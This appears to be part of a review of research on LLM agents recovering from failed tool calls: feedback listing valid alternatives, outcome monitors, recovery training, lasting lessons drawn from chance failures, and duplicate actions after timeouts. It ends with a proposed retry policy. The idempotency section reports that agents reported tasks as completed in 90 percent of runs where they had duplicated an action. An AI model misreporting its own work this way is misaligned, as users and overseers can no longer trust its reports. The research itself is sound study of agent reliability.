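Telling an agent that a call is wrong may not be enough for it to find a correct one. In *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, Ray and Goyal (2026) tested how much listing the alternatives helps. Two models played 50 short text-based games. In each game, a model wrote a plan of up to four commands and had four attempts to get it right. In one game, a model tried to open a chest that was already open. The feedback could include the rejected command and its place in the plan, and could also list up to 12 commands that were valid at that moment.

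| Feedback | Games won, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Games won, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original error message | 14 of 50 | 8 of 50 |
| Place and rejected command | 18 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| Place, rejected command and valid commands | 36 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

Most of the gain came from the list of valid commands. Ordinary sentences worked about as well as a structured record with the same information. Extra attempts helped little without new information. In a subset of 15 games, models that saw only the original error won no more games with eight attempts than with four.

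Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Outcome Monitors*, found a similar effect with tools that fail silently. Their software learns simple rules from normal results, such as that a certain number is always positive. When a result breaks a rule, the software keeps the result and attaches a warning. The warning describes the problem and lists the tool and any available substitutes, and the agent decides what to do.

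On 80 difficult ToolMaze tasks with silent faults, the warnings raised the average completion rate of four DeepSeek and Qwen models from 10.9 to 28.1 percent. The agents already had instructions to check unexpected results, so a general reminder had not been enough. After a warning, the agents switched to a listed substitute in 48.6 percent of cases, called some other tool in 33.5 percent and retried in 14.0 percent.

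In a separate test with two of the models, a warning without the list of relevant tools was no better than no warning, and restoring the list raised completion by 11.4 percentage points. The agents could already see every listed tool in their schemas, so the list only showed them which ones were relevant. It included at least two options in 91.5 percent of cases, so it usually did not point to a single answer.

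On tasks without a fault, false warnings coincided with five extra failures and five extra successes in 114 pairs of runs. When the faults imitated incidents from a real system, the software detected only about 46 percent of them, and the completion rate did not improve. Most agents finished those tasks despite the fault.

None of these studies compared familiar tools with unfamiliar ones. A list of substitutes could help an agent that trusts a familiar tool too much, but it could equally help one that has overlooked the alternatives.

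### Training on failures

Training can also teach a model how to respond to errors, so the harness doesn't have to supply advice each time. Part of this ability may come with general skill. *CRITICTOOL* (2025), a test of how well models critique failed tool calls, found that models better at using tools were generally also better at critiquing failed calls.

Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues (2025), in *PALADIN*, built a training set of about 50,000 runs from ToolBench, a large collection of tool-use tasks:

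1. A program inserts failures into the runs, such as timeouts and damaged output, and cuts each run off at its first error.
2. GPT-5 receives the task, the tool schemas, the conversation and the error. It also has a catalogue of more than 55 failures with suitable responses, such as pausing before a retry after HTTP 503 or reporting the problem after HTTP 403.
3. GPT-5 continues the run by retrying, correcting the call, switching tools or stopping with an explanation. It marks these steps as recovery.
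4. The model learns to imitate the repaired runs, with extra weight on the recovery steps. About 20 percent of the training runs contain no failure, so that the model keeps its ordinary skills.

When the trained model meets an error in use, the system also looks up the most similar failure in the catalogue and applies the response listed there. The table shows the percentage of failures from which each model recovered:

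| Model | No further training | Trained on successful runs | PALADIN without the lookup | Complete PALADIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.8 | 32.8 | 61.4 | 89.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 37.7 | 33.5 | 73.3 | 94.7 |
| AM-Thinking V1 | 49.9 | 51.4 | 81.2 | 96.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.8 | 49.2 | 48.6 | 79.8 |

For three models, training on recovery examples worked much better than training on successful runs, even without the lookup. Llama-3.1-8B gained nothing from the recovery examples unless it also had the lookup, which provides feedback at the time of the error. The scores may be too favourable, because GPT-5 wrote the recovery examples, simulated the tools and graded the results using guidelines that specified the expected responses.

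In *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger*, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) trained models to write a short diagnosis before correcting a call. They took correct runs and introduced one of four mistakes into each: calling tools in the wrong order, repeating a call needlessly, choosing the wrong tool or giving it the wrong arguments. A language model simulated the error message and drafted the diagnosis, which people then edited. The original call served as the correction. The researchers then trained the models with reinforcement learning.

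Given five attempts, Llama-3.1-8B repaired 6.8 percent of failed calls before this training and 26.4 percent after it. It repaired 12.6 percent with only a prompt to reflect and 16.9 percent after supervised fine-tuning.

The method improved corrections more than decisions about which tool to use. In a separate test, Qwen3-4B's score rose from 13.5 to 17.0 percent on tasks with missing parameters, but only from 19.0 to 19.5 percent on tasks with missing functions. Every training example ended with a valid call, so the models got no practice in recognising when to stop. *ReGRPO* (2026) uses similar examples for agents that work with images, and some of its plans for fixing an error involve switching tools.

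### When one failure becomes a lasting rule

Some agents write down a lesson after each run and read it before the next, so a failure can affect later tasks. Nakayashiki (2026), in *Lessons from Luck*, tested whether a chance failure could turn such an agent against a good tool. Each of 256 invented tasks had two tools and a log of each tool's last 180 to 365 runs. The better tool had succeeded in 80 to 93 percent of its runs and the worse one in 50 to 70 percent.

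A model read about a run in which the better tool had failed with a temporary error, then wrote a lesson. A new session of the same model received the lesson, the complete log and the result of that run, and chose a tool for the next one. The single failure should hardly have affected this choice, since if a tool has succeeded in 153 of 180 runs, one more failure lowers its success rate only from 85.0 to 84.5 percent.

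Across 11 models, the new session chose the worse tool in 11.6 percent of cases after reading the lesson, compared with 0.4 percent after reading an irrelevant note. After reading the lesson, Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool in 39.1 percent of cases, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. One lesson written by Opus 5.5 described a single failure as "expected variance".

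In three misleading lessons that Nakayashiki printed, the model advised switching tools after an error within a run. In the next session, it applied this advice to its first choice of tool, before anything had gone wrong. So advice that makes sense right after a failure can do harm as a permanent rule.

Some of these choices may have been reasonable, because the better tool could still have been down. The lesson's effect was 18.1 percentage points when the log had no information about whether failures were independent, and 4.2 points when it included a statement that they were. In the second case, choosing the worse tool was clearly a mistake.

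The rate of wrong choices fell from 11.6 to 7.5 percent when the instructions for writing lessons had the writer first judge whether the decision had been sound given what was known beforehand. It fell to 3.1 percent when the same instruction was used for successes and failures and also allowed the writer to say that nothing needed to change. Lucky successes were much less of a problem, as the models chose the worse tool again in only 0.4 percent of cases after it happened to work once.

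### When a failed call has worked

A call that returns an error may already have taken effect, as in the earlier payment example. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026) simulated such faults in two office tasks. In one, an agent had to activate a customer's account and send exactly one welcome message.

When faults were frequent, an agent that retried without checking duplicated an action in 72 percent of runs of the customer task and 76 percent of runs of an invoice task. The rate was 20 percent in both tasks when software first checked whether the call had taken effect. The comparison may exaggerate the problem for ordinary agents, because the first agent was instructed not to check.

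In a separate run of the customer task, checking without ever retrying completed about 80 percent of tasks, checking and then retrying completed about 72 percent, and retrying without a check completed 58 percent. The two versions with a check did about equally well, so most of the benefit came from the check. A retry can repair a real failure, but it also gives something another chance to go wrong.

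In *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, Li (2026) instructed nine recent models to perform every action exactly once. When a call had worked but its confirmation was lost, the strongest models duplicated the action in only 0.5 percent of runs, because they checked before retrying. Weaker models duplicated it in 18 percent.

The strongest models still duplicated the action in 56 percent of runs when the first request took effect after the check. A request that times out may be lost, or it may take effect later, for example after 90 seconds. A check after ten seconds shows no change in either case. Retrying fixes the first case but creates a duplicate in the second. Li proves that checking alone cannot solve this unless the agent knows the longest a request can remain in progress.

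Idempotency keys prevent duplicate actions, even when the first request arrives after the retry. When Li made every tool that changes something accept a key, the share of runs with a duplicate fell from 28 to 4 percent. The remaining duplicates occurred when an agent left out the key on its first attempt or changed it for the retry. Agents rarely noticed that they had duplicated an action. They reported the task as completed in 90 percent of the runs where this happened.

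### A policy for the next call

These results suggest the following procedure, although none of the studies tested it as a whole:

1. Before a call that changes something, the harness attaches an idempotency key if the tool accepts one.
2. After an error, the harness tells the model whether the failure is transient, fixable or permanent. It puts this information in a new message after the failed call, with suitable advice and a short list of tools that could do the same job. If the cause is unclear, it says so instead of guessing, because wrong advice can start a futile series of retries.
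3. If a call that changes something ends in a timeout or server error, the agent repeats it with the same key. Without a key, it checks whether the change has happened and continues if it has. Otherwise it waits until the first request can no longer take effect, then checks again before retrying. If it doesn't know how long that takes, or has no way to check, it stops and asks a person.
4. After a transient failure of a harmless call, the agent waits for as long as the service requests and then repeats the call. If the call fails again and there is a good alternative, the agent switches. In the earlier Bayesian example, two failures were enough to justify this. If there is no alternative, a few more attempts with longer pauses are reasonable.
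5. After a fixable failure, the agent changes the part of the call that caused the error and does not send the same call again.
6. After a permanent failure, the agent switches to a suitable tool that needs no greater permissions than the task requires. If there is none, it stops and reports the error without making up a result.
7. After the task, the system adds the outcome to the tool's record of successes and failures. It does not store a rule against the tool because of one error.

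In the weather example, the agent would repeat the request once after the HTTP 500. If it got the same error again, it would call the new service. The next day it could try the well-known service first again, because two errors during one outage are weak evidence of how reliable that service usually is.
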